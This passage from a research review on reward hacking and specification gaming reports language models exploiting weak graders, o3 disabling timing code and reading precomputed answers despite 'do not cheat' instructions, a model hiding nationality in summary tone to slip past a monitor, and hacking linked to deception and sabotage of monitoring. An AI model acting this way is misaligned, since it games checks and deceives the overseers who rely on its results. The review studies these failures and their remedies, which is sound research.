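- It could return an object that counts as equal to anything.
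- It could add a settings file that changes failures into passes.

A stricter grader, which played no part in training, checked whether the solutions really worked.

In one version, the prompt described these exploits. The pass rate rose on the weak grader and stayed near zero on the strict one. Telling the models not to hack delayed and reduced the behavior but did not stop it. In the other version, the prompt didn't mention the exploits, but the models had read about them in synthetic documents earlier in training. All four models still learned to hack. Hu and colleagues also used a model's answers as examples for other models to copy. Models that had only read the documents, or had only had the RL training, passed on almost no hacks. This suggests indirectly that the hacking required both knowledge of the exploits and pressure from RL.

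The design follows Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production RL, which supplied knowledge of the exploits in the same two ways. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a model that learned to hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, although researchers don't fully understand why.

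An agent can also learn about the grader during the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, and it disabled part of the timing. METR's leading explanation for the higher rate is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but those tasks may also be harder, and they used different supporting software.

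### Whether more capable models game less

Greater capability could reduce gaming, because a model that understands what its designers want might do it. The agent in CoastRunners had no concept of a race. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the model that raced properly in the text version of the boat race, didn't need a description of the task. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a sibling model of the same size, had a hidden score of about −9. Its score rose to 22 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, still well below the other model's 48.

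But Qwen3-235B-Thinking did not behave well in every environment. In the supervisor task, its visible reward was about 26 and its hidden reward about 12. Its hidden score was near the maximum in a third environment, which tests whether an agent avoids a tile that can shut it down. However, its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect, so a high hidden score can come from a misunderstanding.

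A model that understands what the user wants may still not do it. After o3 had produced a plan to hack the speed task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On a different task, o3 planned to hack in 80 percent of 20 attempts, and the rate stayed at 80 percent when METR added "Please do not cheat" to the prompt.

Comparisons between models give mixed results on whether more capable models hack more. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents hard problems and let them edit the test files. Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less than its less capable ones, but hacking showed no significant trend over time across all developers. Rogero cites three other studies. In two of them, more capable models generally hacked more, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. In the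 third, more capable models hacked less.

Task difficulty could explain part of this disagreement. A model that can solve a problem has little to gain from gaming it. Suppose one model cannot solve 40 percent of a benchmark's tasks and games half of those, for an overall rate of 20 percent. A better model cannot solve only 10 percent and games 80 percent of those, for a rate of 8 percent. The better model looks safer, although it is more likely to game a task it cannot solve. On a harder benchmark, where it cannot solve 60 percent of the tasks and still games 80 percent of those, its rate would be 48 percent.

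Gabor and colleagues' results fit this pattern. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers in one of 145 ordinary problems and in four of nine problems whose tests rejected some valid solutions or contradicted the instructions. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that hacking may have moved to harder tasks instead of declining.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues helps separate whether a model can exploit a grader from whether it does. Without further training, models were shown ten submissions from an agent that had learned to hack, all of which had passed the weak grader, and asked to solve new problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B copied the hack in 0.4 percent of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 85 percent. The newer Claude Opus 5 copied it in 17 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. A weak model may fail to recognize or use an exploit, but the rates also varied widely among the strong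 models. More capable models can use more exploits, but whether they do also depends on their training.

Giving a model more time to think has a smaller effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning, so their gaming did not rise steadily with effort.

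Even if more capable models game less often, each case can do more harm. A boat that circles in a lagoon damages nothing outside the game. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests.

### Optimizing over a shorter horizon

An exploit like that takes many steps, and an early step may look harmless to whoever is scoring it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive for such plans by shortening the horizon over which RL optimizes. Ordinary RL reinforces an action for everything that follows, so at step i it maximizes

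rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps only the first term and adds an approval score, Aᵢ:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

The approval score is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance. The method can optimize each step as strictly as before. It is less precise only in that it ignores an action's later consequences.

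In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Suppose that simple and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and that the code then passes all of the simple tests but only 60 percent of the thorough ones. Ordinary RL trains the model on the total reward, which is 2 for simple tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write simple tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the score for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favor simple tests.

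The experiment turned out much like this example. Ordinary RL reached a higher measured reward than MONA but wrote worse code, as judged by separate high-quality tests. Models sampled the exploit during training under both methods, so MONA's advantage came from not reinforcing the exploit rather than from poorer exploration.

In the second experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

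The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalyzed published data from a version trained with PPO. The agent hacked 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary RL. Under MONA, it never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

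Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in the grid. With accurate approval, agents that optimized one step at a time did the task properly, and longer horizons led to hacking. With noisy approval, agents with a short horizon often failed at the task and agents with a long one still hacked, but an intermediate horizon could avoid both problems. Similarly, an intermediate number of samples can work best in best-of-N.

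MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have hard-coded the expected outputs when it wrote the code. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge reliably.

The approval also must not depend on what actually happens. In one variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and then scoring the copy's decision. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, so the hacking returned.

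The method also loses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that experts at first thought was a mistake. An overseer who agreed with them would have withheld approval, so MONA would probably not have learned the move. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the designers want the program to win. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would try better monitoring first. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

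In practice, a learned model would often have to supply the approval. Heath tried this in the camera task by training classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to hacking. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have avoided hacking only because it had not yet learned to do much.

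## Evolution strategies compared with policy-gradient RL

Evolution strategies (ES) average the reward over many noisy copies of a network, so they should game a proxy less than policy-gradient RL does if exploits depend on precise weights. One small experiment on a language model supports this prediction. Other work from 2026 shows that ES can damage a model in ways the proxy doesn't measure and can still game a reward.

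### The ES update

The form of ES in most current research comes from *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Qiu and colleagues simplified it for language models. Starting from weights θ, one step works as follows:

1. Draw N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, with one number for each weight. Every number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
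2. For each list, make a copy of the network with weights θ + σ·εₙ and measure its reward, Rₙ. The constant σ sets the size of the noise.
3. Subtract the average reward from each Rₙ and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result Zₙ.
4. Replace θ with θ + α·(1/N)·Σ Zₙ·εₙ, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a network has one weight, and two copies with noise of +1 and −1 earn rewards of 3 and 1. Step 3 turns the rewards into +1 and −1. The sum in step 4 is then (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 2. Half of that is 1, so the weight rises by α.

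The quantity that these steps increase is the average reward of the noisy copies:

J(θ) = average of R(θ + σε) over the noise ε

To find its slope, write z for the weights of a noisy copy. J(θ) is then the integral of R(z) times the probability density of z, which is a normal curve centered on θ. Moving θ shifts the curve but leaves R alone. The slope of a normal curve with respect to its center is its height times (z − θ)/σ², and (z − θ)/σ² equals ε/σ. Therefore

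slope of J = (1/σ) · average of R(θ + σε)·ε

Step 4 estimates this average from N copies, up to a constant factor. Subtracting the average reward in step 3 doesn't change the expected direction, because the noise averages to zero. The formula doesn't use the slope of R, so the reward can jump abruptly, as a game score or a test result does. Policy-gradient RL also averages over noise, but its noise is in the choice of actions, and the weights stay fixed while it samples.

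### Narrow and broad exploits

A case with a single weight shows which exploits this averaging removes. Suppose that the reward near some solution is a bell-shaped bump of height A and width w, so that it equals A·e^(−x²/2w²) at distance x from the peak. Averaging over normal noise of size σ spreads the bump to a width of √(w² + σ²). The area under it stays the same, so its height falls to

A · w / √(w² + σ²)

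The following made-up solutions have this form, and the noise is σ = 0.3.

| Solution | Height | Width | Height after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Narrow exploit | 3 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Broad exploit | 3 | 0.5 | 2.57 |

An optimizer that scores single points ranks both exploits above the intended solution. ES ranks the narrow exploit below the intended solution but the broad one far above it. At this noise level, ES ranks an exploit of height 3 above the intended solution if the exploit's width is more than about 0.1.

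Any σ above about 0.14 lowers the narrow exploit's averaged height below the intended solution's, but no σ does this to the broad exploit. Even when the noise is very large, the averaged heights are proportional to A·w, which is 1.5 for the broad exploit and 1 for the intended solution. Noise can also do harm if the intended solution is the one that needs precise weights, because averaging flattens its peak.

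Differences in width matter more in real networks, which have many weights. If a bump has the same width in several directions, the shrinking factor applies once for each direction. With ten such directions, the intended solution keeps 0.650 of its height and the broad exploit falls to 0.645, so the exploit ends up slightly lower. The effect depends on how many directions there are in which noise disturbs a behavior, and that number may vary greatly between exploits.

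Lehman and colleagues demonstrated several of these effects in landscapes with two weights by comparing ES with a method that follows the slope at a single point. In one landscape, the reward rises along a path that keeps narrowing. The slope-following method reached the end, but ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway because most of its noisy copies would have fallen off the path further along. Stopping early helps if such a path ends in an exploit, but it makes ES miss the intended solution if that is at the end.

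Another landscape had a peak with a hole in its center where there was no reward. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole. Many of the noisy copies landed on the high ground around it and scored well, but the unperturbed network, which a developer would normally use, got no reward. In a third landscape, a strip with no reward separated the starting point from better solutions. ES with large noise crossed the strip because some of its copies landed on the far side, while the slope-following method got stuck. Averaging can therefore lead ES to a distant, broad exploit that a gradient method would not reach.

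Lehman and colleagues' humanoid walking test shows that the robustness of ES comes from averaging and not from evolution in general. They took ten networks each from ES, a genetic algorithm and the policy-gradient method TRPO, all with about the same reward. They made 1,000 random changes to each network and compared its median performance after the changes with its original performance. The ES networks held up best and the genetic algorithm's held up worst, even when the changes were only as large as the mutations in its own training. The TRPO networks came in between, although TRPO never perturbs weights at random. A genetic algorithm scores each candidate at a single point, so it does not directly favor broad solutions. The test did not measure specification gaming.

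### How large the noise must be

With very small noise, ES just estimates the ordinary gradient. In the landscape with the hole, ES with σ = 0.002 behaved much like the slope-following method. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2020) argues more broadly against treating ES as a distinct kind of optimizer. It proves that as the number of weights grows, the ES update becomes the same as that of finite differences, a standard method that estimates a slope by trying small changes.

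The proof relies on the fact that nearly all random vectors with many entries have almost the same length. With n weights, the length is close to σ√n. For a network with 7 billion weights and σ = 0.001, it is about 84, with a standard deviation of less than 0.001. Finite differences divides each change in reward by the length of the trial step, which does not change the direction of the update when all steps are equally long.

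The proof doesn't rule out smoothing, because finite differences with equally large steps would smooth the reward too. Raisbeck and colleagues note that both methods follow the slope at θ only if σ is small. They suspected that ES works well because it usually approximates the ordinary gradient, and they knew of no evidence that it works when the noise is too large for that approximation.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of rewards, the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient if the noise scale, σ, shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights, d, increases. At 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012. Qiu and colleagues used a σ between 0.0005 and 0.0015 in their gaming experiment, roughly 40 to 125 times as large. This suggests that their version of ES smoothed the reward, but the theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give a cutoff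 for any particular network.

### Rewarding a language model for short answers

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with GRPO by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer concisely. For each prompt, they chose a shortest correct answer as the reference and penalized the model for the difference in length between its answer and the reference. Because this proxy measures only length, "Yes" would earn full marks on a test prompt that asks for a primary color and has "Red" as its reference answer.

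Each setting ran four times for 1,000 steps. ES used 30 noisy copies per step, and GRPO sampled 30 answers per prompt. The table gives averages and standard deviations on the test prompts, on a scale where the best answers score about 1. It covers only settings with an average reward above 0.85.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original model | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | In some runs |
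| GRPO, KL penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | In some runs |
| GRPO, KL penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | None seen |
| GRPO, KL penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | None seen |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | None seen |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | None seen |

The gaming answers were short strings of nonsensical symbols instead of words. The first two rows average only the GRPO runs that did not produce them. ES produced no such answers, even though it had no KL penalty.

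Weaker optimization of the proxy can't explain the difference, because ES with the larger noise earned the highest reward in the table. At a similar reward, GRPO had about twice the KL divergence of ES, so ES may have found a less disruptive way to shorten answers. But KL divergence doesn't separate the runs that gamed the proxy from those that didn't. GRPO settings without gaming had average KL divergences as high as 1.59, and the figures varied widely between runs.

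The evidence is limited in other ways. The models were trained on only two prompts, a sum and a riddle about penguins, and tested on eight. Four runs without gaming are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true gaming rate as high as 53 percent. Pooling all 12 ES runs, four at each of three noise levels, lowers that limit to 22 percent. Qiu and colleagues measured reward and KL divergence but not the share of correct answers, so short answers that were real words but wrong would have been harder to notice than nonsense. A modest KL penalty also stopped the gaming under GRPO, although developers would have to find the right strength for each task.

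The result may also depend on how well the researchers set up GRPO. On Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression with a given value, Qiu and colleagues reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 37.3 percent accuracy with ES and at most 14.8 percent with GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained the same model on the same puzzle and got 53.0 percent with ES and 56.4 percent with GRPO. If the choice of software and settings can reverse the ranking on accuracy, it could also change how often models trained with GRPO game a reward. No one seems to have published an independent replication of the gaming comparison.

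### Possible reasons for the difference

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is averaging, as in the bump example. This is plausible for strings of odd symbols, but they did not measure how wide the exploit was. They could have done so by adding noise of the size used in ES to a GRPO model that had learned to write nonsense, then checking whether it still earned a high reward.

The paper's other explanation concerns exploration. GRPO samples each token at random, so it has many chances to produce a rare, exploitable symbol. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being such a symbol, a 200-token answer has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, which GRPO can then reinforce. In the paper's version of ES, each noisy copy always writes its most probable next token, so a rare symbol appears only if the noise makes it the most probable.

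If the averaging explanation is right, gaming should return as σ gets smaller, but if the exploration explanation is right, it should return when the noisy copies sample their tokens at random, whatever the value of σ. ES didn't game the reward at any of the three noise levels tested, and it used the same method of choosing tokens at all three, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward better than noise in the tokens does, but they acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for this yet.

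### An exploit that survived the noise

The bump example implies that ES will fail against broad exploits, and a later experiment appears to include one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) used ES to train models to recognize what they know. Three of its four authors had also worked on the conciseness experiment. The model received each trivia question in two separate conversations, once to answer it and once to say whether it knew the answer.

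One version of the reward gave a point when the model claimed knowledge and answered correctly, or denied knowledge and answered wrongly. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way learned to reply "I don't know" to every question, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. A model that always denies knowledge and never answers correctly earns the highest possible score without any self-knowledge.

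Like the Q\*bert loop that ES found, this exploit is probably broad, although Park and colleagues did not test that. The model only has to give the same response to every question, and small changes to the weights are unlikely to disrupt such simple behavior.

Reducing the learning rate prevented the collapse, but accuracy still fell from 42.9 to 35.7 percent, so gentler optimization reduced the gaming without eliminating it. Changing the reward to add a point for each correct answer worked better. Refusing every question would still earn an average of 1 point, more than the 0.96 the model would have earned before training. But the model trained on this reward answered 41.9 percent of questions correctly and matched its claims to its results 68.9 percent of the time, for an average of 1.11 points.

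### Drift and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues took the low KL divergence of their ES models as a sign that the models had kept their earlier abilities. Two replies from 2026 dispute this.

Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. With ES, accuracy on Countdown was close to its maximum after about 200 steps. Further training hardly improved it, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling, to about 10 percent below its best level. With GRPO, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed stable. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left around 95 percent of the weights almost unchanged, whereas ES changed most of them.

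Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used ES and GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, one after another. The two methods reached similar accuracy on individual tasks, but ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent under ES and rose to 78.3 percent under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 points under GRPO.

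Most of the movement under ES turns out to be a random walk. Consider a weight that has no effect on the reward. The noise in that weight is unrelated to the scores Zₙ, so the sum in step 4 averages N random numbers that have nothing to do with the task. Their average isn't exactly zero. Its variance is 1/N, and the weight therefore moves at random with variance α²/N at every step. Over T steps and d such weights, the expected squared distance is

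α² · T · d / N

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights. The formula treats every weight as irrelevant to the task, yet it predicts the total distance almost exactly:

| After training on | ES steps so far | Predicted distance | ES distance | GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
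| Reading comprehension | 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The useful part of the update is tiny compared with the rest. ES and GRPO moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Models partway between the two solutions performed about as well as either, as one would expect if most of the distance between them has no effect on the task. Park and colleagues also found that much of the movement was unnecessary. Applying only the largest 10 percent of the weight changes from one of their ES models produced about three-quarters of the improvement.

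A random walk can still damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. After 100 steps, a typical weight has drifted by about 0.0014, nearly as much as the noise of 0.0015 that ES adds to each copy. ES favors weights that do the current task well despite noise of that size, but nothing in its objective protects performance on other tasks. Hoy and colleagues suggest that a model's general abilities tolerate random movement up to a certain distance and then decline. By the formula, quadrupling the number of copies per step would halve the drift, but it would also quadruple the computation. Stopping when the task score levels off would also limit the drift.

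Separating the trained task from other tasks helps reconcile the conflicting claims about KL divergence. On Countdown, the first task in the series, ES shifted the model's answers by 0.21 nats and GRPO by 0.38, consistent with what Qiu and colleagues found on short questions. But on tasks outside the current training, the shift was 53 percent as large as on the trained task under ES and 23 percent under GRPO, averaged over three runs, though the ES figure varied widely between runs. Distance between weights is also a poor measure of selection pressure, since ES moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO on Countdown but changed the answers less.

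Neither study measured gaming. Their tasks had answers that a program could check, which left less room for gaming than a reward for brevity does. Forgetting differs from gaming because losing abilities doesn't raise the proxy, but it can lower the model's true value to users just as much. If the true objective includes general knowledge, a model that gains on Countdown and loses more elsewhere could meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

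ES can also forget less than RL. In another experiment, Park and colleagues first taught a model facts about fictional events, then trained it to recognize what it knows. Its accuracy on those facts fell only from 51.6 to 51.1 percent with ES, but to nearly zero with PPO and GRPO.

### Flat solutions in policy-gradient RL

If ES games less because it favors broad solutions, policy-gradient RL that also favors them should game less too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea without ES. Its argument that exploits tend to be narrow assumes that similar answers have similar true values. Under that assumption, if a proxy gives very different scores to two nearly identical answers, at least one score must be wrong. A model at a sharp peak of the proxy produces many such pairs,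 so a sharp peak is a sign of errors in the proxy. The assumption is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

The method subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training toward regions where small changes to the weights change the reward little. To calculate the penalty's effect, it computes the gradient at the current weights, takes a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two.

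One test used a small language model to judge Qwen models trained on grade-school math problems. The judge saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient norm rose as this began. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the models actually solved.

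| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| RL without a penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| RL with a KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| RL with a gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 |

This is better evidence for the value of flat solutions than the comparison of ES with GRPO, because the optimizer is otherwise the same in every row. It also shows that an optimizer can favor flat solutions without using ES. However, the gradient penalty only partly protected against the flawed judge. With the penalty, the smaller model reached 56.2 percent when an exact check of the final answer replaced the judge, about 15 points higher than with the judge.

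Other research links gaming to how the weights change during training. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs that gamed a math reward than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions from a clean run delayed the gaming. This remedy would be hard to apply to ES because its updates point mostly in random directions.

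Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could favor a solution that is flat but wrong, and might then cause gaming instead of preventing it. They saw no such case in their experiments and knew of no proxy that would produce one. The reward that led Park and colleagues' model to refuse every question may be such a proxy. With such a reward, the gradient could stay small throughout, so a developer who relied on its length as a warning sign would miss the problem.

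## How the search space decides which exploits are found

An optimizer can select only from the solutions it tries, and averaging over noise changes which of these it selects. Which solutions it tries depends on how the designers represent the options, where the search starts and what changes the optimizer makes at each step. Two evolutionary methods can differ as much in these respects as an evolutionary method and a gradient method.

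Making an exploit a thousand times more common among the candidates raises a random search's chance of finding it about as much as scoring a thousand times as many candidates would. Changing which candidates a search proposes can therefore have as large an effect as a very large increase in computation.

### Three ways of searching for images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) compared evolution and gradient ascent on the same kind of proxy, an image classifier's confidence that an image belongs to a class such as "starfish" or "baseball". They searched for images that would get a high confidence, and hoped that people would recognize the objects in them. The classifiers were LeNet, which had learned to read handwritten digits from the 60,000 images in MNIST, and AlexNet, which had learned 1,000 classes from the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet.

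They ran evolution with two encodings, or ways of representing an image so that the algorithm can change it. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately, and evolution starts from random noise and changes pixels independently. The indirect encoding uses a small network that calculates each pixel's color from its position. A single change to that network can alter the whole image, and the results tend to be symmetrical or repetitive. The third method, gradient ascent, also changes individual pixels but uses the classifier's gradient to decide how.

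| Method | Confidence on digits | Confidence on ImageNet classes | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, direct encoding | Median 99.99% | Median 21.59% | Static, like an untuned television |
| Evolution, indirect encoding | Median 99.99% | Median 88.11% | Regular patterns, often repeated |
| Gradient ascent | Not reported | Run until it reached 99.99% | Blurry traces of the object |

All three methods produced mostly unrecognizable images, so avoiding gradients did not prevent gaming, but the methods found visibly different exploits. Images from the indirect encoding often contained a distinctive feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, or orange and blue for a starfish in water. A person who is told the class can often see why the classifier chose it.

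The two evolutionary rows are the best test of the search space, because they use the same optimizer and proxy. On ImageNet, switching from the direct to the indirect encoding raised the median confidence from about 22 to 88 percent, even though the direct encoding ran for 20,000 generations and the indirect one for only 5,000. A 256-by-256-pixel image with three numbers per pixel has nearly 200,000 numbers, and independent random changes to them rarely combine into anything the classifier responds to. The direct encoding still reached at least 99 percent confidence in 45 classes, so high-scoring static exists for at least those classes.

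The comparison somewhat exaggerates the weakness of the direct encoding. Each number started with a 10 percent chance of changing in each mutation, and this chance halved every 1,000 generations. Almost all mutations late in the run would therefore have changed nothing, and the search would effectively have stopped.

Gradients also made a difference. Gradient ascent changed the same pixels as the direct encoding but produced images with 99.99 percent confidence. That figure can't be compared with the medians because Nguyen and colleagues stopped the search at that level, and evolution with the indirect encoding also produced many images at or above it. In this case, a better encoding had roughly the same effect on evolution as the gradient had on a search over pixels.

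A search space can contain good solutions that the optimizer doesn't find. On the website Picbreeder, people had used the same indirect encoding to breed images by picking the ones they liked, and many of the results were recognizable. AlexNet's labels for these images often matched what people had called them. The encoding could therefore produce the recognizable images the researchers wanted, but selecting for the classifier's confidence mostly didn't produce them.

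Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the classifiers by adding a class for fooling images and retraining. For ImageNet, median confidence in indirectly encoded images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images in the new class. It had partly learned to detect the encoding, so it might offer much less protection against images from another kind of search. For digits, retraining did not help even after 15 rounds.

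Scoring each image by the average confidence of three different classifiers did not remove the exploits either. Evolution still found images with at least 90 percent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Random search and gradient descent at equal loss

A similar question arises when the search is over a network's weights. Suppose random search and gradient descent both find networks that fit the training data perfectly. If they tend to find the same networks, the optimizer mainly affects how fast the search runs, and the architecture and the data determine which networks it finds.

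This is roughly what the "volume hypothesis" predicts. Under this hypothesis, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes it, the kind of network that gradient descent produces depends, apart from the loss (the training error it reduces), mainly on how much of the space of possible weights each kind occupies. A behavior that many weight settings produce would then be likely under either method.

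In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found strong support for this idea. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. Each run stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded how it labeled 100 new images.

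The network could in principle have labeled the 100 images as odd or even in about 10³⁰ ways, but a few tens of labelings accounted for 90 percent of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues compared these results with an estimate of what they would get by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. The labelings found by both methods accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the random samples. The average error on new images was 1.88 percent with SGD and 1.61 percent with random sampling.

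They got similar results with other architectures, datasets and variants of SGD. Drawing random weights until a network fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so they estimated the outcome with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that matches random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide. They also found smaller differences between optimizers, which depended on training settings.

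Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran the random search directly in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, using a method they call "guess and check". They drew all the weights of a small image classifier at random, tested it on the training examples, and started again if it got any wrong. This is practical only for tiny training sets, and theirs had between 2 and 32 examples. Random guessing labels 32 examples in two classes correctly about once in four billion tries. The networks that passed did about as well on new images as those trained with SGD.

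That comparison was between networks with similar losses, adjusted for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues note in their slides that SGD does much better if networks with different losses are pooled, because most guessed networks have higher losses even though they classify every training example correctly.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) argue that even the matched comparison was unfair to SGD. Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce extreme outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the network first gets every example right. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and training stops improving the network. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change this kind of network's classifications.

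Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks for each method.

| Method | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, original starting weights | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Making the networks wider improved the results of SGD but hardly changed those of random search. Making them deeper worsened both similarly, so the effect of depth came from the architecture.

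The amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that Peleg and Hein used very small training sets, while a recent study that supported the hypothesis used large ones. Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Guess and check would be impractical at these sizes, so they used a method from physics that estimates how many networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The method takes a random walk through the possible weights and steers away from accuracy combinations it has already visited often.

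Across three architectures and two datasets, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues restricted each weight to −1 or +1 to make the count feasible, so ordinary networks might behave differently.

None of these experiments involved gaming in the usual sense, but they are relevant to it because a network that labels every training image correctly and fails on new ones has a high proxy score and a low true value. With 16 training images, networks found by random search misclassified 17.2 percent of new images, compared with 3.7 percent for networks found by SGD, even though both had perfect training scores. This is evidence against the idea that a cruder search is inherently safer. With more training data, fewer bad networks get a perfect score, and the choice of optimizer seems to matter less.

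Mingard and colleagues also found that random sampling strongly favors networks that compute simple functions. If the same holds for networks trained on a reward, both random search and gradient descent will tend to find the exploit whenever it is simpler than the intended behavior, as when GenProg returned an empty list instead of sorting. In RL, the policy's behavior also determines which examples it learns from, a complication that these experiments leave out.

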